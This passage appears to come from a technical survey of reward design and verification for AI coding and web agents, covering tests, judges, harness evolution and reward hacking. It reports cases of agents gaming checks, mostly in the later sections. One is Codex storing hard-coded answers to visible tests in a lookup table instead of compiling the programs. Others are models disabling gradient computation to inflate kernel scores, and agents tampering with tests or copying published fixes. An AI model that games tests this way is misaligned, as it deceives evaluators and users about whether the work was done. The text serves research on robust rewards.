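Both fail before the fix and pass after it. Used as a reward, however, the text search would accept any broken patch that contains `float(number)` and reject a correct one that uses Python's `Decimal` type. A language model therefore checks every script as soon as the agent submits it and rejects those that only match text. On a trial set of 320 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote scripts that distinguished the code before the fix from the code after it in 85.0% of cases, but only 77.8% also ran the code. The smaller model that Chen and colleagues trained for this task reached 82.5% and 78.4%, at lower cost. They used it to build 807,693 environments from 52,960 repositories, and a quarter of the environments are in Python.

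A test can also fail before the fix and pass after it by coincidence. In *REAP*, Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026) met this problem at Meta, where they built a benchmark from developers' requests to a coding assistant. A test unrelated to the change may fail on the old code because the sandbox was slow to start, then pass on the new code. If 500 unrelated tests each have a 1% chance of such a failure, about five of them will look like fail-to-pass tests. REAP uses a model to filter out tests that don't exercise the changed code, then runs the rest three times on the old code and counts only the third run, because the earlier runs often fail during set-up.

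Chen and colleagues had a large model attempt tasks from their environments in five harnesses, kept 500,000 successful rollouts, and continued training a smaller model on them. The smaller model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 50.3% to over 61%. In a separate experiment, reinforcement learning in the environments with a pass-or-fail reward raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's score on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, from about 32% to 42.0%. The 42.0% is the peak of the training curve, so it slightly overstates the result.

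### Other sources of repository tasks

Several other projects supply training material for the same kind of task, but they differ in where the tasks come from and what determines the reward.

| Project | Source of the tasks | Basis of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | Real issues in 11 Python repositories | The project's tests |
| R2E-Gym | Real repositories, made executable at scale | Tests |
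| SWE-smith | Bugs inserted into working code | Tests |
| SWE-RL | Records of past changes to software | Similarity to the real patch |
| SWE-Universe | Pull requests in many languages | A script that an agent writes and the pipeline checks |

SWE-smith creates tasks with a program that adds bugs to working code, which the agent then has to fix. It doesn't need a pull request for each task, and the supply of tasks is almost unlimited. However, Chen and colleagues object that artificial bugs lack some of the complexity of real issues, including the rare and awkward ones.

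SWE-RL does not run code, as Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) note in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. A fixed rule measures how closely the text of the model's patch matches the patch that developers merged, so any recorded change can serve as a training example, even if nobody can get the old project to run. But textual similarity is a poor guide to correctness. In the Django task, a patch with `\A` instead of `\Z` differs from the human fix by one letter but would reject every username, because `\A` matches only at the start of the text. A patch that leaves the pattern alone and checks separately for a trailing newline would be correct but look quite different from the human fix.

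Pan and colleagues used SWE-Gym's tests to filter training examples. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt the tasks, kept 491 rollouts that passed, and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate them. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 7.0% to 20.6%. SWE-Gym and SWE-bench share no repositories, so the model can't have improved by becoming familiar with the test projects during this training. Some of the gain probably came from better agent behavior. Before training, the model repeated the same action three times in a row in 29.4% of its attempts on Verified, and training made such loops less common.

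### Terminal tasks

Terminal tasks rarely come from a pull request, so somebody has to invent the goal, the files and the tests. Pi and colleagues had a language model do this in two ways. It turned existing problems, for example in scientific computing, into terminal tasks by adding input files, packages to install and a required output location. It also created new scenarios by combining three to five basic skills, such as parsing a file and searching a graph. The tasks follow the Terminal-Bench format but lack reference solutions, because Pi and colleagues judged that writing reliable ones would require human checking. Without a reference solution, the pipeline can't confirm that a correctly completed task passes its tests, or distinguish an impossible task from a hard one.

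In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) write a solution and a hidden verifier for each task. The verifier may use private test data but can't check any requirement that the agent can't discover from the instruction or the environment. An agent that had no part in building the task then attempts it. Its rollout can reveal leaked answers, scoring mistakes, and tasks that are easier than their descriptions suggest. In one example, a task asks the agent to implement a core function that the environment already contains, so the agent only has to change a constant. A second agent rebuilds such tasks, and the attempt starts again. Training Qwen3.5-27B to imitate 2,852 rollouts from the resulting environments raised its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 14.2 points.

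*Let It Flow* (2025) describes the ROME project, which runs pull requests and terminal workflows from developer forums through a single pipeline. A review agent executes the reference solution to confirm that the task is solvable, and a separate model looks for solutions that would pass the tests without achieving the goal. This last check covers cases that a before-and-after test can't, because that test runs on only two versions of the code and an agent in training will produce thousands of others.

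### Credit for the change, protection for the rest

Once a repository task has both fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests, a trainer still has to combine them into one number. A plain pass rate won't do, since it rewards an agent for changing nothing. Mehta and colleagues solve this with a gated reward:

reward = gate × (requested checks passed ÷ requested checks)

The gate is 1 if every pass-to-pass test still passes and 0 otherwise. An agent that satisfies 3 of 12 requested checks and breaks nothing gets a reward of 3/12, or 0.25. An agent that satisfies all 12 but breaks one of 100 existing tests gets 0. Terminal tasks have no pass-to-pass tests, so the gate is always 1 and the reward is the share of the verifier's criteria that the agent meets.

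Suppose a group contains those two rollouts, one that satisfies nine checks and one that changes nothing. The trainer standardises the rewards within the group as in GRPO:

| Requested checks passed | Existing tests passed | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 12 | 100 of 100 | 0.75 | 1.63 |
| 3 of 12 | 100 of 100 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 12 of 12 | 99 of 100 | 0 | −0.82 |
| 0 of 12 | 100 of 100 | 0 | −0.82 |

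An all-or-nothing reward would give all four rollouts 0, and the model would learn nothing from them. The gated reward favours the rollout that passes nine checks. It gives the one that passes all 12 no more reward than doing nothing, so the model can't raise its reward by breaking existing behaviour to add new behaviour.

Partial credit suits these tasks better than competition problems, where it did little. Mehta and colleagues had experts write each task as a list of separate requirements, with one or more checks for each. The fraction of checks passed is then closer to a count of finished requirements, so it is a better measure of progress. Their model improved on all six outside benchmarks tested.

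The gate also makes the reward sensitive to unreliable tests. If each existing test has a 0.1% chance of failing even when the code is correct, a perfect rollout on a task with 100 such tests gets 0 about 10% of the time. With 750 existing tests, it would get 0 about 53% of the time, and SWE-Gym's tasks average about 760 tests each. Any rule that requires every test to pass has this problem, so large test suites need repeated runs like REAP's before they can serve as a gate.

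### Checking the final state

On websites and in customer-service systems, the verifier usually checks the state of the site or system after the agent finishes. WebArena has 812 tasks on working copies of five kinds of site, including a shop, a forum and the code-hosting service GitLab. At the end of a task, fixed rules check for signs of success, such as a confirmation message or the expected content on a page.

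*WebAgent-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used these rules directly as a reward of 1 or 0. It trained models on 647 of the tasks and evaluated them on the other 165, a subset called WebArena-Lite. The models were first trained to imitate 9,460 demonstrations, then trained on the live sites with a version of GRPO for many-step tasks. The table gives the percentage of the 165 tasks that each model completed.

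| Model | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.1 | 20.0 | 33.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.5 | 20.6 | 44.8 |

The two sets share no tasks, but they use the same sites and scoring rules. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025), which uses the same split, adds that many WebArena tasks resemble one another. The result therefore shows that the models got much better at using these particular sites, but it gives little evidence of how they would do on others.

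The rules also reject some successful runs. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) had people review the GPT-5.5 runs that the rules had marked as failures. In each of four set-ups, the reviewers found that between 9 and 14 of the 165 tasks had been completed, often with a correct answer in a format the rules didn't accept. In the best set-up, the rules passed 51 tasks and the reviewers added 12, so the rules had rejected 19% of the successful runs. Training this agent only on the accepted formats and ways of stopping could raise its score from 30.9% to 38.2%. Wei and colleagues' 24-point gain from reinforcement learning on Llama is probably too large to come from formatting alone, although a weaker model may lose more answers this way than GPT-5.5 does. The reviewers didn't look at runs that had passed, so the audit gives no rate for false successes.

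In τ²-bench (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the agent serves a customer played by another language model, and both may have tools that change the state of the system. A program creates the tasks in the telecom section by combining small parts. For example, one part turns on the customer's airplane mode, lists the action that turns it off again, and supplies a check that the phone is connected. The program confirms that the task remains unsolved until all the listed actions are taken and that the checks pass afterward. SWE-Universe applies the same before-and-after test to a pull request. The telecom program produced 2,285 tasks from 15 groups of parts.

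Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, trained two small Qwen models in the benchmark's retail section, where the reward depends on whether the shop's database ends in the right state. They used 80 tasks for training and 34 others for evaluation. The 4-billion-parameter model improved from 46.7% to 53.9%, while the 2-billion-parameter model fell from 41.2% to 40.2%. The larger model's 7.2-point gain equals about two and a half of the 34 tasks, so it is weak evidence that the training worked.

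The simulated customer is part of the environment, and its errors can make the reward inaccurate. Barres and colleagues found that the customer made errors in 40% of conversations in the retail section of the original τ-bench, and critical errors in 12%. An agent that correctly carries out a mistaken request may then get a reward of 0. When Bao and colleagues hid 40% of the customer's sentences from the agent, the trained 4-billion-parameter model's score fell to 41.2%. Further training with such incomplete messages did not reliably help.

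A correct final state doesn't always mean that the agent did its job. If a customer asks for a refund that the shop's policy forbids, the database should stay unchanged, but it would also stay unchanged if the agent did nothing. *EnvFactory* (2026) combines the state check with a comparison between the agent's tool calls and a reference sequence, and subtracts a penalty for long sequences. The comparison rewards the agent for looking up the right information, which doesn't change the database, but it can also penalise a valid sequence that differs from the reference.

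In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use a language model as the final judge of whether an agent completed its task. They generated 1,000 artificial services with databases and 10,000 tasks. For each task, a program compares the database before and after the rollout, and the judge reads that comparison together with the agent's actions. The judge can recognise, for instance, that a tool timed out and the agent wasn't at fault. They evaluated their agents on three tool-use benchmarks whose environments they had not designed, which is a harder test of general skill than new tasks on familiar sites.

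### False passes and false failures

A false positive is an incorrect solution that passes, and a false negative is a correct solution that fails. In an evaluation, each shifts the score by one task. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen team, 2026) points out that in training, both push the model in the wrong direction.

In a group of eight rollouts with two correct patches and an all-or-nothing reward, each correct patch has an advantage of 1.73 if the tests judge all eight correctly. If the tests reject one of the correct patches because it names a function differently, its advantage drops to −0.38, the same as for the six wrong patches, and the update makes a correct solution less likely. The advantage of the patch that passes rises to 2.65, which also pushes the model towards the test author's preferred naming. A wrong patch gets the same 2.65 if it is the only one that passes.

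If the tests reject every correct answer, all eight rollouts get 0 and the model is not updated. Such a task wastes computing time without misleading the model, but it is easily mistaken for a very hard one. The Qwen team found that tasks its model never solved were defective much more often than tasks it solved often. Some instructions were only a few words long or referred to a private Slack discussion, and some tests required a typo in the output.

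To find these tasks, the team built a judge agent that enters the container, reads the code and tests, and runs commands. It decides whether the instruction is clear enough to act on and whether the tests match it. On tasks that people had labelled, the version that was best at judging the match had an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 91 out of 100 for clarity and 81 for the match. The judge assessed the match more accurately when it could see the human fix. The match is harder to judge than clarity because the agent has to work out what the tests cover.

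The team then trained an internal Qwen-Turbo model with and without the filter. The model trained on filtered tasks did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of repository tasks, and about the same on SWE-bench Verified. *The Verification Horizon* gives training curves but no final scores, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. The filter removes bad tasks but can't stop an agent from looking up the original fix for a good one, so the team separately monitored rollouts for this.

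### Judging web pages

Tests are poorly suited to requests such as "build a booking page", where the result has to look right and respond to clicks. The Qwen team first tried static judges, which are language models that score a page from screenshots and, in some versions, its source code. Each task had a checklist of about 26 items covering functions, content, layout and appearance.

With these checklists, the judges ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91, but they agreed with people on only 34 to 41% of individual pairs of pages. The second result matters more for training because a trainer compares several pages that one model made for the same request, and errors that average out over 671 tasks don't average out within one such group.

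When static judges supplied the reward, the model learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer styling and script code. Screenshots and source code don't reliably show whether a form rejects bad input or a menu opens, so the judges could score longer code higher even if it worked no better.

The interactive judge operates the page. A model reads the request and a description of the page, then writes a full list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form. A program carries them out in a real browser and records what happens, and a second model scores the recording against the checklist. Planning all the actions at once takes fewer model calls than deciding after each step, but if the page responds unexpectedly, the remaining actions may no longer work.

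With this reward, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher than with either static judge. The judge still receives the source code, so the improvement comes from adding evidence of how the page behaves. In another experiment, the team had a Qwen-Plus model make four pages per request and trained it on the ones the interactive judge preferred. Its score in an internal human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. This is stronger evidence than the training curves because people did the scoring, but the team didn't train a comparison model on a static judge's choices.

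## Benchmark scores as feedback without retraining

Benchmark scores can be used to improve a system without changing the model's weights. The model can use test results to correct its work before submitting it. A separate search process can also change the model's instructions, tools or control loop and keep the version that scores higher.

### Revising code until the tests pass

Most coding agents work in a loop:

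1. The agent reads the task and writes a first version of the code.
2. It runs the visible tests.
3. If a test fails, the error message goes into the model's context.
4. The model revises the code, and steps 2 and 3 repeat until the tests pass or the budget runs out.
5. The agent submits the code, and the benchmark's hidden tests decide the score.

A real bug report rarely comes with a test, so many agents have a model write one from the report. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, measured how reliable such tests are on 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. One existing tool wrote a patch for each issue and another wrote a test. If the test failed on the old code and passed on the patched code, the loop stopped. Otherwise, a model read the error logs and chose whether to revise the patch or the test, for up to 15 rounds. A revised pair replaced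 the previous one only if it had a higher value of

(F + P + C) / 3

Here F is 1 if the test fails on the old code, P is 1 if it passes on the new code, and C is the share of changed lines that the test runs.

One issue asks Django's admin pages to display a stored value as JSON, `{"foo": "bar"}`, instead of as a Python dictionary, `{'foo': 'bar'}`. The generated test checks exactly this example, and the first patch fails it. The revised patch converts the value to JSON and, if the conversion fails, shows the placeholder for an empty field. It passes the generated test but fails the hidden tests, which include a dictionary that JSON can't represent. The page should still display that dictionary in Python's notation, but the revised patch shows the placeholder instead. This is test overfitting, where code passes the visible tests but fails hidden tests of the same behaviour.

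The table counts the patches that passed the generated test, and how many of those failed the benchmark's own tests.

| Model | Passed before revision | Of these, wrong | Passed after revision | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 229 | 50 (21.8%) | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 58 (33.0%) | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

The overall rates rose only slightly because most of these patches had passed without revision. Of the 22 patches that Claude repaired, 14 were wrong. Patches that passed on the first try were correct 78% of the time, compared with only 36% for those that passed after revision. Part of that difference comes from the tasks, because an issue is probably harder if the first patch fails on it. One of the eight correct repairs replaced a patch that already passed the hidden tests, and the loop broke two other patches that had been correct, so the net gain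 was five tasks out of 449.

Ahmed and colleagues then tried to reduce overfitting by showing the model less information. They first hid the test, then also hid the diagnosis, which included the suspected faulty line.

| What the model saw | Claude: repaired | Claude: correct | GPT-4o: repaired | GPT-4o: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test and diagnosis | 22 | 8 | 22 | 9 |
| Diagnosis only | 18 | 5 | 17 | 5 |
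| Only that the test had not yet passed | 14 | 6 | 16 | 5 |

With less information, the models produced fewer wrong repairs but also fewer correct ones, and the share of wrong repairs didn't reliably fall. These counts are too small to rank the three options, but they suggest that a model needs the same detail to fix the bug as it does to fit a narrow test.

The loop works better with better tests. When Ahmed and colleagues gave it the benchmark's own tests of the requested change, the number of tasks Claude resolved rose from 229 to 243. Even then, 5.8% of the Claude patches that passed those tests broke existing behaviour, as did 11.3% of GPT-4o's. Low test coverage may be a simpler warning sign of overfitting. The generated test typically ran every changed line in correct patches, but median coverage of the changed lines was below 80% in overfitted ones.

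### Larger programs

A bug fix changes a few lines, and a handful of tests can cover much of what matters. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, studied what happens when an agent builds a whole program from a specification. Their 30 tasks range from a JSON parser, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent can run the visible tests as often as it likes, and each checks one feature. The hidden tests combine those features in ways that the specification already requires. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, and a hidden test may need all three in one query. The measure is

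gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Nearly all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, so the gap depended mostly on the hidden ones. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. Doubling the length would add about eight points. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Length predicts the gap only roughly, accounting for about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

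Individual programs show what can lie behind a gap:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| C compiler, early version | 53% | 43% |
| C compiler, version the search selected | 97% | 0% |
| SQL database | 100% | 35% |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% |

The compiler that passed 97% of the visible tests recognises each test program and prints a stored answer instead of compiling it. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which shares its name with the 2021 model, got these answers by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler, and stored them in a 2,900-line table. The same run had earlier produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines, but the search program kept the table because it compared versions only on the visible tests.

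Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote a separate piece of code for each feature, and the pieces didn't work together. In the SQL database, the code that groups rows couldn't find columns that came from joining two tables. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, but much of it may be ordinary unfinished work. The hidden tests are harder, so even a programmer who never saw the visible tests would probably do worse on the hidden ones. A comparison with agents that work from the specification alone would show how much of the gap comes from optimising against the visible tests.

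Adding visible tests didn't reliably close the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combine features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database but grew by 25 points on the C compiler. Longer searches didn't remove the gap either. Stronger models had smaller gaps, so the gap may be smaller for models newer than those in the study.

By contrast, a person supervised the development of Claude's C Compiler. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its 186,000 lines, testing them against the GCC torture suite, a large public set of C programs. The compiler handles valid programs well but accepts many invalid ones, such as those that call a function with too many arguments, because the torture suite contains only valid programs. Its score on the hidden tests is probably too high because 150 of the 299 come from the torture suite, which the compiler had already passed in full.

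### Searching for faster code

The lookup table won because a program outside the agent compared several versions and kept the one with the highest visible score. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (ICLR 2026 workshop on self-improving AI), an earlier study by the SpecBench team, measured how often this kind of search finds changes that raise the score without improving the program. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 each edited a program for up to 100 rounds, with a visible score after each round.

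In 43 tasks from KernelBench, the program was a kernel, a small routine that runs on a graphics processor. The visible score was the kernel's speed on its own, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole model using the kernel. In ten tasks from ALE-Bench, a set of scheduling, packing and similar problems, the visible score covered a few test cases and the hidden score covered the full set. The team counted a result as reward hacking if the visible score improved but the hidden score didn't. This happened in 73.8% of the kernel runs and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench runs.

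The kernel figure probably overstates how often the models cheated. Some did exploit the measurement, for example by switching off the calculation of gradients, which training needs. But a real improvement to a kernel can also fail to show up in the hidden score. If a kernel takes up 2% of training time and becomes 1.5 times as fast, the whole training run speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.98 + 0.02/1.5) ≈ 1.007

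Measurement noise can easily hide a gain of 0.7%, and the study would then count a real improvement as a hack. This objection applies less to the ALE-Bench figure because its visible and hidden scores measure the same thing on different cases, though the figure is based on only ten problems.

Longer searches widened the difference. On the kernel tasks, the share of tasks with a visible improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 rounds and 57.8 after 100. Most of the real gains came early, and later rounds mainly raised the visible score.

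The team also had the model review its own history for signs of reward hacking. On kernels, a review after every apparent improvement cut the reward hacking rate from 78.5% to 59.1%. With random reviews, a 15% chance of review after each round lowered the rate to 61.5%, but chances of 10% and 20% left it at about 80%. Nothing obvious explains why only the middle value would work, so some of the benefit may be luck. On ALE-Bench, reviewing every apparent improvement raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

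### Agents that rewrite their own code

The same kind of search can work on the agent itself. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a benchmark score. The model's weights stay fixed, and the agent edits the harness around it:

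1. An archive starts with one simple agent, which has a command line and a file editor.
2. A program picks a parent from the archive. High scores raise an agent's chance, and having many offspring lowers it, but every agent has some chance.
3. The parent reads logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes a new feature.
4. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
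5. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it may go on to 50 more, and the most promising agents on SWE-bench attempt 200 in total.
6. Every new agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent on SWE-bench could view part of a file, replace a chosen piece of text, and have a model pick the best of several attempts at a task. Keeping weaker agents improved the results, with the full method reaching 50.0% on SWE-bench, compared with 39.7% when the program always picked the highest-scoring parent and 23.0% when it always picked the newest. A version in which the original agent made all the edits reached 39.0%, which suggests that better coding agents are also better at improving agents.

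Zhang and colleagues ran the search separately on SWE-bench Verified and on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. They then scored each winning agent on the other benchmark.

| Search benchmark | Scored on | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, tasks from the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot, 50 tasks from the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
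| Polyglot | Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

On Polyglot, the gain shrank from 24 points on the search tasks to 16.5 on the full benchmark. The full benchmark includes the search tasks, so the gain on the remaining tasks is probably smaller still. The agent from the SWE-bench search, which used no Polyglot tasks, did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent from the Polyglot search. This is good evidence that some of the SWE-bench agent's new features are useful in general. The Polyglot agent's improvements transferred much less well, adding 4.5 points on SWE-bench.

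Some gains also depended on the model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the original model, the SWE-bench agent's features raised the score from 19.0% to 59.5%, though the tasks came from the same benchmark subset. The Polyglot agent's features, developed with o3-mini, added only 1.2 and 1.3 points with two Claude models.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two later systems that vary the design. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides the search with a measure of how productive all of an agent's descendants are, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while it works on a task.

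### Harness gains on unseen tasks

Several attempts per task can raise a score without making any one attempt better, so a fair test of an evolved harness gives the original harness the same number of attempts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with three models and five rounds. When test results were unavailable, the original harness averaged 68.2% and the evolved one 67.4%. The original harness scored 72.3% when the model made five independent attempts and chose one.

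Wang and colleagues also gave the search access to the test results. In one experiment, the search used all 89 tasks, and they scored the evolved harness on the same tasks. In another, they used 45 tasks to evolve the harness, 10 to choose a version, and the remaining 34 to score that version. The table gives pass@1 before and after evolution.

| Model | Same 89 tasks | 34 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
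| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.9 → 73.0 | 63.3 → 64.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.9 → 78.6 | 72.1 → 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56.9 → 57.4 | 54.4 → 53.0 |
| Average | 67.6 → 69.7 | 63.2 → 63.2 |

Evolution gained only about two points even on the tasks it searched, so it had little improvement to carry over to held-out tasks. This explains the flat held-out result more simply than severe overfitting, which is how Wang and colleagues interpret it. These models already solved most of the tasks with only a command line, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine started from an agent that solved one task in five.

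Evolution helped far more on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual games whose rules the agent has to discover. With the same limit on actions, letting Claude Opus 4.8 revise its memory, skills and tools during each game raised its score from 43.3 to 77.5. The agent adapted to each game separately and was scored on that same game, so the result shows that feedback can help an agent adapt to a new problem, but not that it produces a harness that is useful for other problems.

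In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement*, the harness search on 36 Terminal-Bench tasks had more success on the other 53. The main system, Arbor, keeps a tree of ideas in which each branch records what the agent tried, what it learned and how the attempt scored. General-purpose coding agents did the same job for comparison.

| Harness | 36 search tasks | 53 other tasks |
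|---|---|---|
| Starting version | 21 (58.3%) | 37 (69.8%) |
| Improved by Codex | 23 (63.9%) | 39 (73.6%) |
| Improved by Claude Code | 27 (75.0%) | 38 (71.7%) |
| Improved by Arbor | 26 (72.2%) | 41 (77.4%) |

Claude Code's harness solved six more of the search tasks than the starting version but only one more of the other tasks. Choosing by search scores alone would have favored it over Arbor's harness.

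Arbor's advantage is less certain than it looks in the table, because the 53 tasks weren't fully held out. Whenever a candidate did well on the search tasks, Arbor scored it on the 53 and adopted it only if it beat the current version there. It tried 17 ideas and adopted three. The final score is therefore the best of several on the same tasks, which probably inflates it. Arbor leads Claude Code by three tasks, so a little inflation could account for much of the lead.

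Arbor improved a web-search harness using BrowseComp, a set of questions that require extensive browsing, and the researchers then ran the harness on two other benchmarks without further changes. Its score rose from 25.5% to 31.5% on HLE and from 61.0% to 69.0% on DeepSearchQA, although the DeepSearchQA result varied by more than six points between runs. The harness gained 22 points on BrowseComp questions that Arbor hadn't used to improve it, so perhaps a third of the improvement carried over to the other benchmarks.

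Newer studies are designed to test harnesses on tasks that the search did not use. *HarnessCompass* (2026) evolves a harness on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and reports results on the other 450 separately. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) draws each batch of training tasks from five benchmarks, so an edit has to work for several kinds of task. It also tests the result on five benchmarks that the search never used.

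### Choosing training data by score

An agent can also use scores to decide what another model should learn. In ParetoRSI-Gym, which Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PARETORSI-GYM*, introduced, the agent's own weights stay fixed while it selects training data for a small language model. Each run has five rounds:

1. The agent searches the public library Hugging Face for datasets in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and code.
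2. It chooses up to 40,000 examples, some training settings, and an earlier version of the small model to continue from.
3. A fixed program trains the small model on those examples.
4. The agent receives the new model's scores on five visible benchmarks, along with its answers, and updates its notes for the next round.

After the last round, the researchers score the models on questions the agent never saw. For code, the visible benchmark is MBPP+ and the hidden one is HumanEval+. In the other four subjects, the hidden questions come from the same benchmark as the visible ones, which makes them a weaker test of general ability.

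Claude Code with Opus 5 did best. For each of three small models, the researchers took the version with the highest visible score, and these versions gained an average of 2.3 points on the hidden questions. The average gain was 0.6 points with Codex, while a third agent, CheetahClaw, produced an average loss of 0.3. The largest single gain was in medicine, where one model rose from 23.7% to 38.5%. That model had often failed to end its answer with the letter of an option, so part of the gain came from learning the answer format.

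Choosing the version with the best visible score helped. In seven of the nine combinations of agent and model, that version wasn't the last one. With Claude Code and Qwen3-4B, the final version averaged 0.7 points below the untrained model on the hidden questions, while the one with the best visible score was 1.7 points above it. The visible scores were noisy, but informative enough to detect rounds that had made the model worse.

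In one run, the agent also used benchmark scores to correct a bad choice of data. It had picked mathematics examples with short solutions, because more of them fit within its limit on training text. The small model began to write shorter solutions too, and its mathematics score fell by 20 points. The agent saw the drop, switched to long worked solutions, and brought the score back above its starting level in the next round.

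The evidence that visible and hidden scores move together is weaker. For Codex and Qwen3-4B, the researchers plotted both scores during training. On code, the visible score stayed within three points of its starting value while the hidden score rose by as much as 11, so the agent hadn't just fitted the visible questions. But across three training seeds, the same pair finished an average of 1.2 points below the untrained model on HumanEval+, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points, so the 11-point rise may be mostly noise.

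The agents relied on scores and dataset descriptions far more than on the data. In 49 of the 50 logged rounds, the agent didn't open a single full example from the tens of thousands it was choosing between. In another experiment, an agent collected the candidates, and a person reviewed them and chose what to train on. Averaged over the five subjects, the person's choices scored 6.9 points higher than the best agent's on one small model, 1.0 higher on another, and 0.3 lower on the third.

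## Learning to pass the checks without doing the task

When Codex stored the answers to its visible tests in a table instead of compiling the test programs, the shortcut affected only that project because the model's weights didn't change. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, so a shortcut that earns a reward on one training task becomes more likely on the next, and the trained model can keep taking such shortcuts on benchmarks and in real work.

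In coding tasks, an agent can look up the published fix instead of working one out, alter the tests or the program that runs them, or write code that handles only the visible test cases. Ahmed and colleagues found that models also fit their code to visible tests without further training, but training can make such behavior more frequent.

NIST, the US standards agency, counts a solution as cheating on an evaluation if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model broke a stated rule or should have recognized the violation. This definition suits measurement because a copied fix is equally poor evidence of programming skill whatever led the model to copy it. NIST adds that loopholes make comparisons unfair, since models that exploit them outscore models that stick to the intended task.

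### How a rare shortcut spreads

With an all-or-nothing reward, a shortcut that passes earns as much as a correct solution. Suppose a model takes the shortcut in a share h of its attempts at a task. The shortcut passes with probability c, and an ordinary attempt passes with probability q. In a simplified version of training, each step multiplies the probability of each approach by exp(ηr), where r is its average reward and η is the step size, then rescales the two so that they add up to 1. At every step, the odds of the shortcut, h/(1 − h), change by the factor

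exp(η(c − q))

The shortcut therefore spreads whenever it passes more often than an ordinary attempt. The table uses an η of 0.1 and a shortcut that always passes and initially appears in one of every 1,000 attempts.

| Ordinary attempts that pass | Steps until half of all attempts use the shortcut |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 73 |
| 50% | about 138 |
| 90% | about 691 |

The shortcut becomes dominant on hard tasks first. On a task with a 5% pass rate, it appears in less than 1% of attempts for the first 24 steps, so a developer who reads a few dozen rollouts will probably see nothing wrong. Later, its share of attempts rises from 10% to 90% in 46 steps.

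Real training is less smooth because it can reinforce only what the model tries. If a shortcut appears in one out of 1,000 rollouts, a batch of 1,024, the size Li and colleagues used, has a 64% chance of including it.

Shortcuts also transfer between tasks more easily than solutions do. The right patch for Django's username validator won't help with the next issue, but altering the tests works wherever the sandbox allows it, so rewards from many different tasks can strengthen the same behaviour. If an agent fixes the bug and also tampers with the tests, GRPO can reinforce the tampering along with the fix, because it assigns one advantage to the whole rollout.

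### A proxy score that rises while quality falls

The best-known demonstration of this divergence is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used a language model that answers ordinary instructions. Because human ratings would have cost too much, a large "gold" reward model stood in for true quality. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, then optimised answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

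They measured how far optimisation had moved the model by d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The gold score R, relative to its starting value, followed these curves:

- Choosing the best of n answers: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

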